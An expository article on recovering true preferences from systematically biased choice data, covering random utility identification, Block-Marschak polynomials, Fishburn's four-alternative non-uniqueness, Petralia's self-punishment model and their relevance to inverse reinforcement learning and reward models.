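# Recovering true preferences from systematically biased choices: random utility identification and reward learning

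## Choices, rankings and the problem of inferring what someone wants

Inferring people's preferences from their repeated choices is an old problem in economics and psychology and a newer one in machine learning. It is hard because people don't always choose what they like best, and when they don't, the deviation often follows a pattern. For example, a dieter avoids the tastiest dishes in particular, and a guilty person turns down the largest rewards. The question is whether an observer who sees only the choices can still find the preferences behind them.

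A person eats lunch every day at a canteen that serves salad, pasta and pizza, and over many lunches picks salad 60% of the time, pizza 30% and pasta 10%. A learning system that orders for this person would probably rank salad first, pizza second and pasta last. The numbers come from an example by the economist Angelo Petralia, whose *Harmful Random Utility Models* (2024) explains them differently. The person likes pizza best, then pasta, then salad, but is on a diet whose strictness varies. On lax days the person eats pizza. On stricter days the person rules out pizza and eats pasta, and on the strictest days, which are 60% of the total, rules out both and eats salad. The system would therefore order the dish this person enjoys least.

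The three percentages don't favour Petralia's story over the obvious one. Someone who loves salad but sometimes chooses something else would produce the same percentages, and so would a queue of a hundred people, sixty of whom love salad.

### Menus, rankings and distortions

A *menu* is the set of alternatives a person chooses from on one occasion. The canteen's full menu is salad, pizza and pasta; when the pasta runs out, the menu is salad and pizza. The *choice frequencies* are the probabilities that the person picks each alternative from each menu. Economists call the full set of these probabilities a stochastic choice function. Much of the theory assumes that the observer knows them exactly. No real observer does, but the assumption isolates what would remain unknown even with unlimited data.

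A *ranking* is a strict order of all alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Three dishes allow six rankings and ten dishes allow 3,628,800. In a *random utility model*, chance draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution and the person takes the best available alternative according to that ranking. The probability of choosing x from menu A is therefore

P(x, A) = the sum of Pr(R) over every ranking R in which x is the best alternative in A.

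The same distribution must explain the choice frequencies from every menu. This requirement makes the model testable, because almost any explanation can fit the frequencies from a single menu.

The *true preference* is the ranking (or, later, the reward function) by which a person's choices should be judged, though the choices may not follow it. A *distortion* is a ranking that is derived from the true preference by a stated rule and that the person follows instead. In Petralia's model, the rule moves the best few alternatives to the bottom in reverse order. If the true preference is pizza, pasta, salad, demoting one dish gives pasta, salad, pizza, and demoting two gives salad, pasta, pizza. The *distortion class* is the set of all distortions that a model allows for a given true preference. In this example it contains three of the six possible rankings, which are the two above and the true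 preference itself, because Petralia includes the case in which the rule demotes nothing.

*Identification* means that perfect knowledge of the choice frequencies would leave only one possible value for whatever is being inferred. Where it fails, observing more choices does not help. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the defining challenge for economists, who mostly work with records of behaviour that they did not control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, have usually had simulators that generate as much data as they like, and have worried more about computing time. This difference partly explains why so many of the exact results about recovering preferences come from economics.

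### One person who varies, or many who differ

A random utility model can describe either one person whose ranking changes from day to day or a population whose members have fixed rankings that differ from one another. Petralia allows both readings, so the table may record one subject choosing many times from each menu or many subjects choosing from the same menus. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of who chose what, which a pooled table does not include.

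The difference hardly matters to a caterer deciding how many salads to make, but it matters a great deal for a system that acts on someone's behalf. If the canteen serves a hundred people with settled, undistorted tastes, every ranking in the mixture is somebody's true preference, and an observer who has recovered the mixture has nothing left to correct. If the figures describe one person with one stable preference, at most one of the rankings is the true one, and the others are moods, mistakes or acts of self-denial. The population version of Petralia's model is a mixed case, in which everyone shares the same true ranking and people differ only in how harshly they punish themselves. Petralia notes that this makes sense for alternatives such as sums of money, where a shared ranking is believable.

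### The Boltzmann choice rule

Learning systems seldom estimate a distribution over all possible rankings. Their designers usually assume a formula instead, and the most common one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*. It gives each alternative x a numerical value v(x) and sets the probability of choosing x from menu A at

P(x, A) = exp(β·v(x)) / Σ exp(β·v(y)),

where the sum runs over every alternative y in the menu, x included. The positive number β measures how closely choices follow values. With β near zero the person picks almost at random; with a very large β the person nearly always takes the best. For single choices economists call this the Luce or logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

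The rule, which looks like a description of error, is also a random utility model. In this model, every alternative x receives a score v(x) + ε(x)/β before each choice, and the person takes the alternative with the highest score. The noise terms ε(x) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Ties have probability zero, so each draw of the noise produces a strict ranking of all the alternatives.

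To derive the formula, suppose the noise on x is t. A rival y then scores lower than x if its own noise is below t + β(v(x) − v(y)), which has probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(β(v(y) − v(x)))). We multiply these probabilities over all the rivals and average over t, using the Gumbel density e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t)). The exponents add, giving the integral of e^(−t)·exp(−S·e^(−t)), where S is the sum of e^(β(v(y) − v(x))) over the whole menu. This integral equals 1/S, which is the Boltzmann formula.

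With β set to 1, the canteen figures imply that salad's value exceeds pizza's by ln 2, or about 0.69, and pizza's exceeds pasta's by ln 3, or about 1.10. Some set of values will match any three positive percentages, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the Boltzmann rule. A second menu can test the rule, because the rule implies that the odds between two dishes do not depend on what else is on offer. With salad off the menu, the person should therefore take pizza 75% of the time, but Petralia's dieter takes it 30% of the time. An observer can reject the rule only by seeing choices from both menus.

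### Random error and structured bias

Gumbel noise is a simple case of random error. It has the same distribution for every alternative and is independent across alternatives. Under these conditions, a person picks the higher-value alternative more often, however noisy the individual choices are. With enough observations, the order of the choice frequencies therefore gives the order of the values.

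A structured bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, so more observations make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The standard error on salad's 60% share is about five percentage points after 100 lunches and about half a point after 10,000. As the data accumulate, a system that assumes the Boltzmann rule and observes only choices from the full menu assigns a higher and higher probability to salad being the favourite.

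Error and bias are easier to tell apart by definition than in data. Psychologists have long studied preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. They do this much more often in one direction than in the other, which looks like bias. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, asked whether the asymmetry could arise if each person had a set of rankings and drew one at random for every decision. Some distributions of rankings do reproduce the pattern, though Braga found them hard to justify. So a systematic pattern in someone's choices does not prove that the person is failing to follow a true preference, since it may come from an unusual mixture of sincere rankings.

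### Rewards, policies and learning from behaviour

Choosing lunch is a single decision, but driving or keeping house involves a sequence of actions, each of which changes what the person can do next. Describing such sequences requires extending the vocabulary used for single choices.

A *reward function* gives states, actions or outputs a numerical score that represents what the person wants. It replaces a ranking when there are too many alternatives to list, or when it matters how much better one is than another. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the common framework for the economic and machine-learning work. A person in state s takes action a, receives the reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor between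 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and the person tries to maximize the expected discounted total.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Barring ties, the best policy in a Markov decision process picks a single action in each state, as Rawat and Rust point out, yet people observed in the same state do different things. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, the sequential version of random utility, assume that the reward of each action includes a shock that the person sees and the observer does not, generally with a Gumbel distribution. Researchers in the "maximum-entropy" school of machine learning assume instead that the person earns a bonus for spreading the policy over several actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the two and shows that they yield the same softmax rule. *Efficient Inference for Inverse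 Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds another interpretation of the entropy version, in which the spread reflects the caution of an observer who chooses, among all the distributions that match certain features of the behaviour, the one that assumes the least beyond them.

These explanations predict the same choice probabilities but imply different things about what the person wants. If private shocks cause the variation in choices, the person really does want pizza on the days they choose it, and serving the usual salad would be a mistake. If the variation comes from a taste for variety or a gap in the observer's knowledge, the reward from pizza is the same on those days as on any other.

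*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. An inferred reward function can help predict what people would do in situations they have never faced, where copying their past behaviour is of little use. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour offers no direct guide to how drivers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated what the same drivers would do under taxes that Denmark had not tried. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million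 trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

A *reward model* is a learned function that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Engineers usually fit it to human comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers and marks the better one. This suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule in advance. Each comparison is a choice from a menu of two, and the standard fitting formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is the Boltzmann rule for menus of that size. If the raters favour long or flattering answers for reasons they would reject on reflection, the scores will reflect that bias too.

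### From psychophysics to machine learning

Psychologists built the first models of this kind to describe judgements of physical sensations. Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two stimuli compares two noisy impressions of them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the choice rule now named after him from the axiom that the odds of picking one alternative over another do not change when other alternatives are added to or removed from the menu. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959) studied the more general problem of choices that come from randomly drawn rankings. Economic theory had assumed absolute consistency of choice, which experience did not support, and they wanted to replace it with a stochastic kind of consistency. Their discussion paper appeared in print in 1960, and most later work cites that date.

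Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a practical tool. In ACCESS Magazine, he credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and describes a distribution of tastes in which changing costs lead some people to switch from one alternative to another. This population reading suited economists, who wanted to forecast demand and were not particularly interested in how one traveller's preferences varied over time. In 1987, John Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions.

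Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into artificial intelligence in 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, and found that there are generally many. They called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for picking one. Economists would have called it a failure of identification. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields, which began separately, have since converged on much the same mathematics, in which this difficulty is central.

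### Three questions

Inferring a preference from choices involves three separate questions, and it is easy to answer one and think the whole problem is solved.

Not every table of choices could have come from a mixture of rankings. Suppose the person chooses pizza on 30% of days when all three dishes are on offer, but on only 20% of days when salad is unavailable. No mixture fits, because any ranking that puts pizza above both pasta and salad also puts it above pasta, so removing salad can't lower pizza's share.

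Two different mixtures of rankings sometimes produce exactly the same choice frequencies on every menu. When they do, more observations of the same kind cannot show which one the person is drawing from.

Even a unique mixture gives only a list of rankings and their probabilities, without identifying which ranking, if any, is the true preference. The dieter follows their true preference, which puts pizza first, 30% of the time, so it is neither the most common ranking on the list nor the rarest. The true preference may also be missing from the list. In another of Petralia's examples, with four alternatives, the person follows each of two distorted rankings half the time and never follows the true one, so they never pick their favourite from a menu that offers anything else. An observer can identify that favourite only by assuming something about how distortions arise from preferences.

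## When choice frequencies reveal a mixture of rankings

A random utility model limits how choice frequencies can change from one menu to another. Suppose a person picks pizza on 50% of days when the canteen serves only pizza and pasta, but on 45% of days when it also serves salad. If the person always picks the dish they rank highest that day, then on 5% of days they rank pizza above pasta but below salad. Their first choices therefore reveal how often they rank the three dishes in the order salad, pizza, pasta. Block and Marschak extended this subtraction to any number of alternatives, and their formula determines exactly which tables of choice frequencies a mixture of rankings can produce.

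### The Block-Marschak polynomials

Let X be the set of all alternatives, D a menu, and x an alternative in D. The *Block-Marschak polynomial* of x in D is

K(x, D) = Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) · P(x, E),

where the sum runs over every menu E that contains all of D, and |E| is the number of alternatives in E. To calculate it, we take the frequency of x in D, subtract its frequency in each menu that has one more alternative, add its frequency in each menu that has two more, and so on up to X.

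If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, K(x, D) is the probability that x is the best alternative in D and worse than everything outside D. Suppose that only two alternatives, v and w, lie outside D. Then

K(x, D) = P(x, D) − P(x, D with v) − P(x, D with w) + P(x, X).

The first term is the share of days on which the person picks x from D. The subtractions remove the days on which x also beats v and the days on which it also beats w. Days on which x beats both are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. The result is the share of days on which x wins within D but loses to both v and w. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, makes the same argument for any number of outside alternatives and extends it to people who name both the best and the worst item on a menu.

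Block and Marschak proved that in a random utility model none of these polynomials can be negative, because probabilities cannot be negative. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the harder converse, that if none of the polynomials is negative, some mixture of rankings produces the table. An observer with complete choice frequencies can therefore test whether a mixture of rankings produces them by calculating the polynomials and checking their signs.

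Samuel Fiorini later found a shorter proof of Falmagne's theorem, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) develops that proof into a picture. The picture has a point for every subset of X. For each option x in a set D, an arrow labelled K(x, D) runs from D to the set that remains when x is removed. A ranking is a route from X to the empty set that removes the favourite first, then the second favourite, and so on. The labels describe a flow in which a total of 1 leaves X and, at every set between X and the empty set, as much flows in as flows out. If no label is negative, we can divide this flow into routes. We pick a route on which every label is positive, give its ranking a probability equal to the smallest label on the route, subtract that amount from each of the route's labels, and repeat until nothing is left. The resulting mixture of rankings reproduces the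 table.

### A worked example

Petralia gives the following frequencies for three alternatives.

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| {x, y} | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| {x, z} | 0.2 | – | 0.8 |
| {y, z} | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For the full menu, the polynomials are the choice frequencies 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For each alternative in a pair, we subtract its frequency in the full menu from its frequency in the pair. The difference is the probability of a single ranking, because the alternative outside the pair must come first and the one chosen from the pair second.

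| Polynomial | Value | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| K(x, {x, y}) | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | z, x, y |
| K(y, {x, y}) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | z, y, x |
| K(x, {x, z}) | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | y, x, z |
| K(z, {x, z}) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | y, z, x |
| K(y, {y, z}) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | x, y, z |
| K(z, {y, z}) | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | x, z, y |

The polynomials for menus of one give the probability that each alternative comes last. For x this is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the same formula gives 0.4 for y and 0.2 for z. None of the polynomials is negative, so a mixture exists. The second table shows it, with probability 0.4 on zxy and 0.2 each on xyz, yzx and zyx. No other mixture fits, because each of the six rankings has its own polynomial, which determines its probability.

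The self-punishment model would produce three of these four rankings from the true preference xyz, but not the most common one, zxy. Petralia uses the example to show that a mixture of rankings need not come from self-punishment. The calculation recovers the mixture equally well whether or not self-punishment produced it, but does not identify a true preference.

### When no mixture fits

Sometimes a new option makes an existing one more popular. Suppose a person picks pizza and pasta equally often, and the canteen then adds a smaller pizza at the same price as the ordinary one. Nobody orders the small pizza, but it makes the ordinary one look like better value, and the ordinary pizza's share rises to 65%. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. The polynomial for pizza in the menu of pizza and pasta is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15. Because this is negative, no mixture of rankings can produce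 these choices.

This failure rules out distorted rankings as well as sincere ones, since either kind is drawn at random before the person looks at the menu. To explain a decoy effect, a model has to let the menu change how the person compares the dishes.

With three alternatives, a table fails the test only if it contains a rise of this kind. With four or more, it can fail even when every added option lowers the shares of the others. Suppose the person picks pizza over pasta on 50% of days, and adding either salad or soup alone lowers pizza's share to 45%. Under a mixture of rankings, pizza would rank above pasta but below salad on 5% of days, and above pasta but below soup also on 5%. Adding both could then lower pizza's share by at most 10 percentage points, to 40%. If its share with all four on offer is 30%, the table fails the test because the polynomial is negative (0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45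 + 0.30 = −0.10).

### Why four alternatives break uniqueness

With three or fewer alternatives, choice frequencies never fit more than one mixture of rankings, but with four they often fit several. Barberá and Pattanaik discussed this problem in 1986, and in 1998 Peter Fishburn published the example that most later work uses.

In one of Fishburn's mixtures, the person follows abcd half the time and badc the other half. In the other, the person follows abdc half the time and bacd the other half. Under either mixture, the person chooses a and b equally often whenever both are on the menu. If only one of them is on the menu, the person always takes it, and from {c, d} takes each half the time. That covers every menu, so the two mixtures have identical choice frequencies, although they have no ranking in common.

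The two mixtures differ in how the person's preference between a and b relates to their preference between c and d. In the mixture of abcd and badc, they prefer c to d on exactly the days when they prefer a to b, while in the mixture of abdc and bacd, they do so on exactly the days when they prefer b to a. Choice frequencies show how often the person prefers a to b and how often they prefer c to d, but not how often they have both preferences on the same day.

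The difference between the two mixtures matters when an assistant has just seen the person pick a over b and must now choose c or d for them while the same ranking still applies. Choosing c is certainly right under one mixture and certainly wrong under the other. The difference also matters for finding the true preference. If that preference is abcd, the person follows it half the time under one mixture and never under the other.

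Counting the unknowns shows that the problem is general. Four alternatives have 24 rankings, so a mixture has 23 free probabilities, since all 24 must sum to 1. A menu of k alternatives gives k − 1 independent choice frequencies. The six pairs therefore give 6, the four menus of three give 8, and the full menu gives 3, for a total of 17, which is six too few to determine the mixture. With ten alternatives, a mixture has 3,628,799 free probabilities, but all the menus together give only 4,097 independent frequencies.

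Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, show which mixtures of rankings produce the same choice frequencies. Fishburn's rankings abcd and badc have the same top two alternatives and the same bottom two, but order each pair differently. Exchanging their bottom halves gives abdc and bacd. Moving equal amounts of probability from a pair of rankings to the pair that results from such an exchange never changes any choice frequency. They also prove that whenever two mixtures have the same choice frequencies, a finite series of these exchanges turns one into the other. For four alternatives, there are six ways to choose the top two, and each allows one exchange, which accounts for all six numbers that choice frequencies leave undetermined.

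### Turansick's condition

It follows that some mixtures are the only ones that fit their choice frequencies, and others are not. Turansick found the dividing line. Write U(x, R) for the set that contains x and every alternative ranked above x in R. A mixture is unique if and only if it does *not* give positive probability to two rankings R and R′ for which there are alternatives x, y and z such that

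- x and y are different, and both R and R′ rank them above z;
- U(x, R) = U(y, R′);
- U(z, R) ≠ U(z, R′).

In words, the two rankings have the same group of alternatives at the top, but they order both that group and the alternatives below it differently. Fishburn's abcd and badc fit this description, with b as x, a as y, and c as z. The top group is {a, b} in both rankings, but c comes third in abcd and last in badc.

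Uniqueness thus depends only on which rankings have positive probability. It never fails with three alternatives, because failure requires at least two members in both the top group and the remainder. Turansick also shows that every failure contains a copy of Fishburn's example within some set of four alternatives, so an observer can look for failures four alternatives at a time.

Turansick proves that recovering just the list of rankings a person follows is no easier than recovering the probabilities of those rankings too. If more than one mixture fits the choice frequencies, then some of the mixtures that fit use different lists.

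With four or more alternatives, a mixture that gives every ranking some probability is never the only one that produces its choice frequencies. The Gumbel-noise model behind the Boltzmann rule is a mixture of this kind. Under the Boltzmann formula, the frequencies still determine the model's values up to a constant. But only the assumption of Gumbel noise rules out the many other mixtures that produce the same frequencies.

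The polynomials have the same values in every mixture that fits, so some conclusions hold even when more than one mixture fits. In Fishburn's example, a and b are always the top two. A ranking's largest possible probability is the smallest polynomial value on its route through Turansick's diagram. For abcd this maximum is 0.5, so its probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The maximum for acbd is 0, so no fitting mixture includes that ranking.

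### Restoring uniqueness by restricting the rankings

The usual remedy is to assume in advance that people follow only certain rankings. Caradonna and Turansick give a general test for whether a proposed list of rankings is restrictive enough for choice frequencies to determine the mixture. Each ranking on the list has a column of zeros and ones that marks its top alternative in each menu. The list passes if and only if no column is a linear combination of the others.

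Checking only for single exchanges of bottom halves isn't enough to show that a mixture is unique. Caradonna and Turansick give an example with six alternatives, in which an equal mixture of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe has the same choice frequencies as an equal mixture of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. Two exchanges in a row turn one mixture into the other, but any single exchange produces a ranking outside these six. A researcher who allowed only these six rankings and checked only single exchanges would wrongly conclude that the mixture was unique.

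By the column test, the list can include at most 18 of the 24 rankings of four alternatives, and at most 4,098 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten, or about 0.1%. Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that the permitted share falls rapidly towards zero as alternatives are added. With many alternatives, an assumption strong enough to guarantee uniqueness therefore excludes nearly every possible ranking.

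**Single-crossing families.** In 2017 Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu proposed a restriction that suits alternatives with a natural order, such as investments from safest to riskiest. They assume the rankings can be lined up so that, for any two investments, once one ranking puts the riskier above the safer, every later ranking does too. The family is called *single-crossing* because each pair changes places at most once. According to *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), people's rankings of lotteries have this property under either of two standard formulas if they differ only in a single measure of risk aversion.

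The restriction leaves only one possible mixture because, as we move along the line, the choice from any menu can only move towards riskier investments. If people choose the safest investment on a menu 30% of the time, those choices must come from the first 30% of the line. The same reasoning shows the choice at any point in the line from every other menu, and those choices together give the ranking at that point.

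However, the order of the alternatives has to come from outside the data, and it can determine which mixture the method recovers. When Turansick applies the method to Fishburn's example, the order a, b, c, d gives the single-crossing mixture of abcd and badc, while the order a, b, d, c gives the one of abdc and bacd. Both mixtures produce the same choice frequencies, so the frequencies can't show that a researcher has picked the wrong order.

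**Expected utility.** Choices between lotteries allow a different restriction. Under expected utility theory, a person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the prizes are €0, €50 and €100, and set the utility of €0 to 0 and that of €100 to 1. Only u, the utility of €50, is unknown, and it may vary from one occasion to the next. If we offer a choice between €50 for certain and a lottery that pays €100 with probability q and nothing otherwise, the person takes the €50 whenever u is greater than q. Repeating the offer with different values of q reveals the whole distribution of u.

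With more prizes there are several unknown utilities, and Fishburn's problem could arise again, because knowing how each utility varies does not show how they vary together. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the mixture is nevertheless unique. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for money prizes. It uses choices between a lottery that gives every prize some chance and another lottery that differs from it slightly. The frequency with which the person chooses the first lottery is the probability that a weighted sum of the utilities falls below some threshold, and varying the second lottery can produce any weights and any threshold. The distributions of all the weighted sums determine how the utilities vary together, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. Fishburn's problem does not arise because each choice between lotteries can depend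 on several utilities at once, whereas in his example no single choice depends on both comparisons.

People often violate expected utility theory, so Lin asked whether uniqueness still holds under theories that describe their behavior better. It holds under only some of them, and even theories that look very similar can differ.

| Family of preferences | What it allows | Is the mixture unique? |
|---|---|---|
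| Expected utility | Only the utilities of the prizes vary | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | One more number, for how the person treats prizes that are better or worse than the lottery's overall value | Yes |
| Weighted expected utility | Each prize also has a weight that multiplies its probability | With three prizes, but not with four or more |
| Betweenness | A mix of two lotteries always falls between them in value | No |

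Lin's counterexample for betweenness is Fishburn's example in geometric form. Two preferences agree on which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize, and swap their orderings of all the lotteries worse than that prize. The number of unknowns does not explain which families of preferences are identifiable. In a model of choice under ambiguity that Lin points to, each preference involves a whole set of beliefs, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe, yet the mixture is unique. Lin's paper leaves open what makes a family identifiable.

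Choice frequencies may also fail to reveal that the assumed family is wrong. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructs a population in which nobody follows expected utility theory, but whose choice frequencies exactly match those of a population in which everybody does. An analyst who assumed expected utility would find a unique mixture that fits the data perfectly but misdescribes everyone's preferences.

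Suleymanov (2024) allows every ranking but requires the mixture to satisfy branching independence. Once we know which alternatives make up the top group, the order within that group must be independent of the order of the rest. Every table of choice frequencies that fits some mixture of rankings fits exactly one with this property. In Fishburn's example, that mixture gives each of the four rankings a probability of 25%.

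Every table of choice frequencies that passes Falmagne's test is consistent with this restriction, so the frequencies can't provide evidence for or against it. The restriction works well as a convention for choosing which of many mixtures to report. As a claim about a person, it implies that their preference between a and b is unrelated to their preference between c and d, but Fishburn's example shows that the data don't determine whether this is true.

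**Restrictions that involve a true preference.** Unlike most of these assumptions, Honda's 2021 model of random cravings distinguishes the person's one true preference from the other rankings in the mixture. Every ranking that the person follows differs from the true preference only in the position of a single alternative. Petralia's self-punishment model also starts from a true preference, and its mixtures always satisfy Turansick's condition.

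Records that link a person's choices can sometimes replace an assumption. If the observer knows that the same ranking lay behind two choices, because the person made them at the same moment, the observer can easily tell Fishburn's mixtures apart by whether the person picks a together with c or a together with d. Lin's 2020 paper shows that for one family of preferences over lotteries with three prizes, joint records of choices from three pairs are enough to recover a mixture that separate frequencies do not determine.

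### When some menus are missing

Falmagne's theorem requires frequencies for every menu, which observers outside a laboratory rarely have. Even with three alternatives, one missing menu can leave more than one mixture of rankings consistent with the data. Suppose that in Petralia's example nobody ever saw a choice between x and z alone. The other frequencies imply only that the person would choose x from that menu between 20% and 40% of the time. Below 20%, K(x, {x, z}) would be negative, and above 40%, K(z, {x, z}) would be. The probabilities of the four rankings that put x or z first stay the same throughout this range, but the 20% of days on which y comes first could be split in any way between yxz and yzx.

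Missing data also make it harder to test whether any mixture fits. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) considers commuters who can walk, drive, or take a bus or train. Ticket revenue shows how many take the bus and how many take the train, but not how the rest divide between walking and driving. The observer can therefore calculate only some of the polynomials, and these may all be non-negative even when no mixture fits.

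Suppose that 30% of commuters take the bus and 20% take the train, and that where there is no train, 55% take the bus. The polynomial for the bus on the menu without the train is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, which passes the usual test. But this is too large if both groups of commuters have the same mixture of rankings, because only the 20% who would have taken the train have a reason to change. Kono and colleagues derive a complete set of extra inequalities, with no redundant ones, that rule out such cases. They also give an efficient method for finding the tightest possible limits on the missing frequencies. Economists often combine all the unobserved alternatives into a single "outside option", but Kono and colleagues show that this can lose some of the restrictions and make the limits wider than necessary.

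A more general test works for any collection of menus. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) states it in a form that goes back to McFadden and Richter. For any list of choices, with repetitions allowed, the frequencies must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking could make. One such list is "x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}". No ranking can make all three choices, since they form a cycle, so the limit is 2. In Petralia's table the total is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is within the limit.

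The observed frequencies fit a mixture if and only if every such list passes. There are infinitely many lists, but most are redundant. Kono and colleagues report that researchers had been searching since the 1980s for a complete set of inequalities, with no redundant ones, for pairwise choices, the only kind of data most reward models use. *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* explains that finding an efficient description is considered infeasible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

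## Recovering a true ranking when the pattern of distortion is known

Even a complete list of the rankings that a person follows does not show which of them, if any, is the person's true preference. To identify it, an observer has to know something about how the person's choices go wrong. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) present a general model in which a person has one underlying ranking that irrelevant details, such as the day of the week, systematically distort. The observer proposes a rule that assigns each possible true preference a distortion class, which is the set of rankings that a person with that preference might display. A ranking remains a candidate only if its distortion class contains every ranking that the person has displayed.

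In one of their examples, a person ranks three political parties twice, once as Left, Centre, Right and once as Centre, Right, Left. The observer believes that the person's errors can swap neighbouring parties but never put the true last party above the true first. Both reports must therefore place the true first party above the true last one. Both put Centre above Right, and they disagree about every other pair, so Centre must be first and Right last. The true ranking is then Centre, Left, Right, which the person never reported.

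Rubinstein and Salant take the displayed rankings as given and ignore how often each one appears. Petralia starts a step earlier, with choice frequencies, and assumes one particular distortion rule.

### The self-punishment model

Suppose the true preference ranks n items from best to worst as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The *i-th distortion* moves the best i items to the bottom in reverse order, which gives

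xᵢ₊₁, xᵢ₊₂, …, xₙ, xᵢ, …, x₂, x₁.

The number i runs from 0, which leaves the true preference as it is, to n − 1, which reverses it completely. These are all the distortions for three and four items:

| Items demoted | True preference abc | True preference abcd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | abc | abcd |
| 1 | bca | bcda |
| 2 | cba | cdba |
| 3 | – | dcba |

The distortion class contains as many rankings as items. With ten items, it contains ten of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The observer knows the rule, but not the true preference or the probabilities of its distortions.

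The motivation is that people sometimes deny themselves pleasure, for instance because they feel guilty, are on a diet or have low self-esteem. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Moral Masochism*, Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues had people write about something that had made them feel guilty, something sad or something neutral, and then give themselves electric shocks. Those who had written about guilt chose stronger shocks, and the stronger the shocks, the more their guilt eased. Psychologists also speak of a "Dobby effect", named after the elf in the Harry Potter books who punishes himself. *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* describes it as guilty people punishing themselves when they cannot compensate their victim.

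These findings make it believable that people sometimes turn down what they like best. But they aren't evidence for the exact rule, because an experiment with shocks can't show whether someone who rejects their three favourite dishes then ranks those three in reverse. The reverse order is an assumption, and recovering the true preference depends on it.

### Why recovery works

Demoting the top i items puts item i + 1 first, so the person chooses item i + 1 from the full menu exactly when they have demoted i items. The frequency of that choice is therefore the probability of the i-th distortion. If the canteen customer's true preference is pizza, then pasta, then salad, the full-menu frequencies of 30%, 10% and 60% are the probabilities of demoting nothing, pizza alone, and both pizza and pasta.

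This gives the probabilities once the observer knows the true preference. To find that preference, the observer can use the fact that self-punishment always demotes the favourite first. Whenever the person demotes anything, the favourite falls to the bottom of their ranking. They therefore choose it only when they demote nothing, so its choice frequency is the same in every menu that offers it with at least one other item. For example, the customer eats pizza at 30% of lunches whether the alternative is pasta, salad or both.

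Usually no other item has this property. If the menu contains only the favourite and some other item y, the person takes y whenever they have demoted anything. For y to have the same frequency in the full menu, they would have to take y there on every one of those occasions, and would never choose a third item. So if the person sometimes chooses each of three or more items from the full menu, only the favourite can have a constant frequency.

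The frequency would no longer be constant if the demoted items kept their original order. On the strictest days, the customer would then rank salad first, pizza second and pasta last. If the canteen ran out of salad, they would eat pizza on those days too, and its share would rise from 30% to 90%. A dieter who can't get salad and picks the tastier of two forbidden dishes is at least as believable as one who picks the less tasty. The two versions of the rule give the same frequencies for the full menu, so distinguishing them requires data on choices from smaller menus.

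### The ordered-composition theorem

The model also determines how the other frequencies change when an item is missing. From any menu, the person takes the best item they have not demoted. If they have demoted everything on the menu, they take the worst item there, because the demoted items are in reverse order. A missing item's share therefore passes to the next available item below it in the true preference, or to the worst item on the menu if nothing there is below it.

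Petralia says that a table of choice frequencies has an *ordered composition* if we can arrange the items in an order x₁, …, xₙ that makes this true exactly. For an item xⱼ in menu A, let x_g be the closest item above it that is also in A, with g = 0 if there is none. If A contains something below xⱼ, the condition is

P(xⱼ, A) = P(x_(g+1), X) + … + P(xⱼ, X).

If xⱼ is the lowest item in A, the sum continues down to P(xₙ, X). Each item's share in a smaller menu is therefore its share in the full menu plus the shares of the missing items it replaces.

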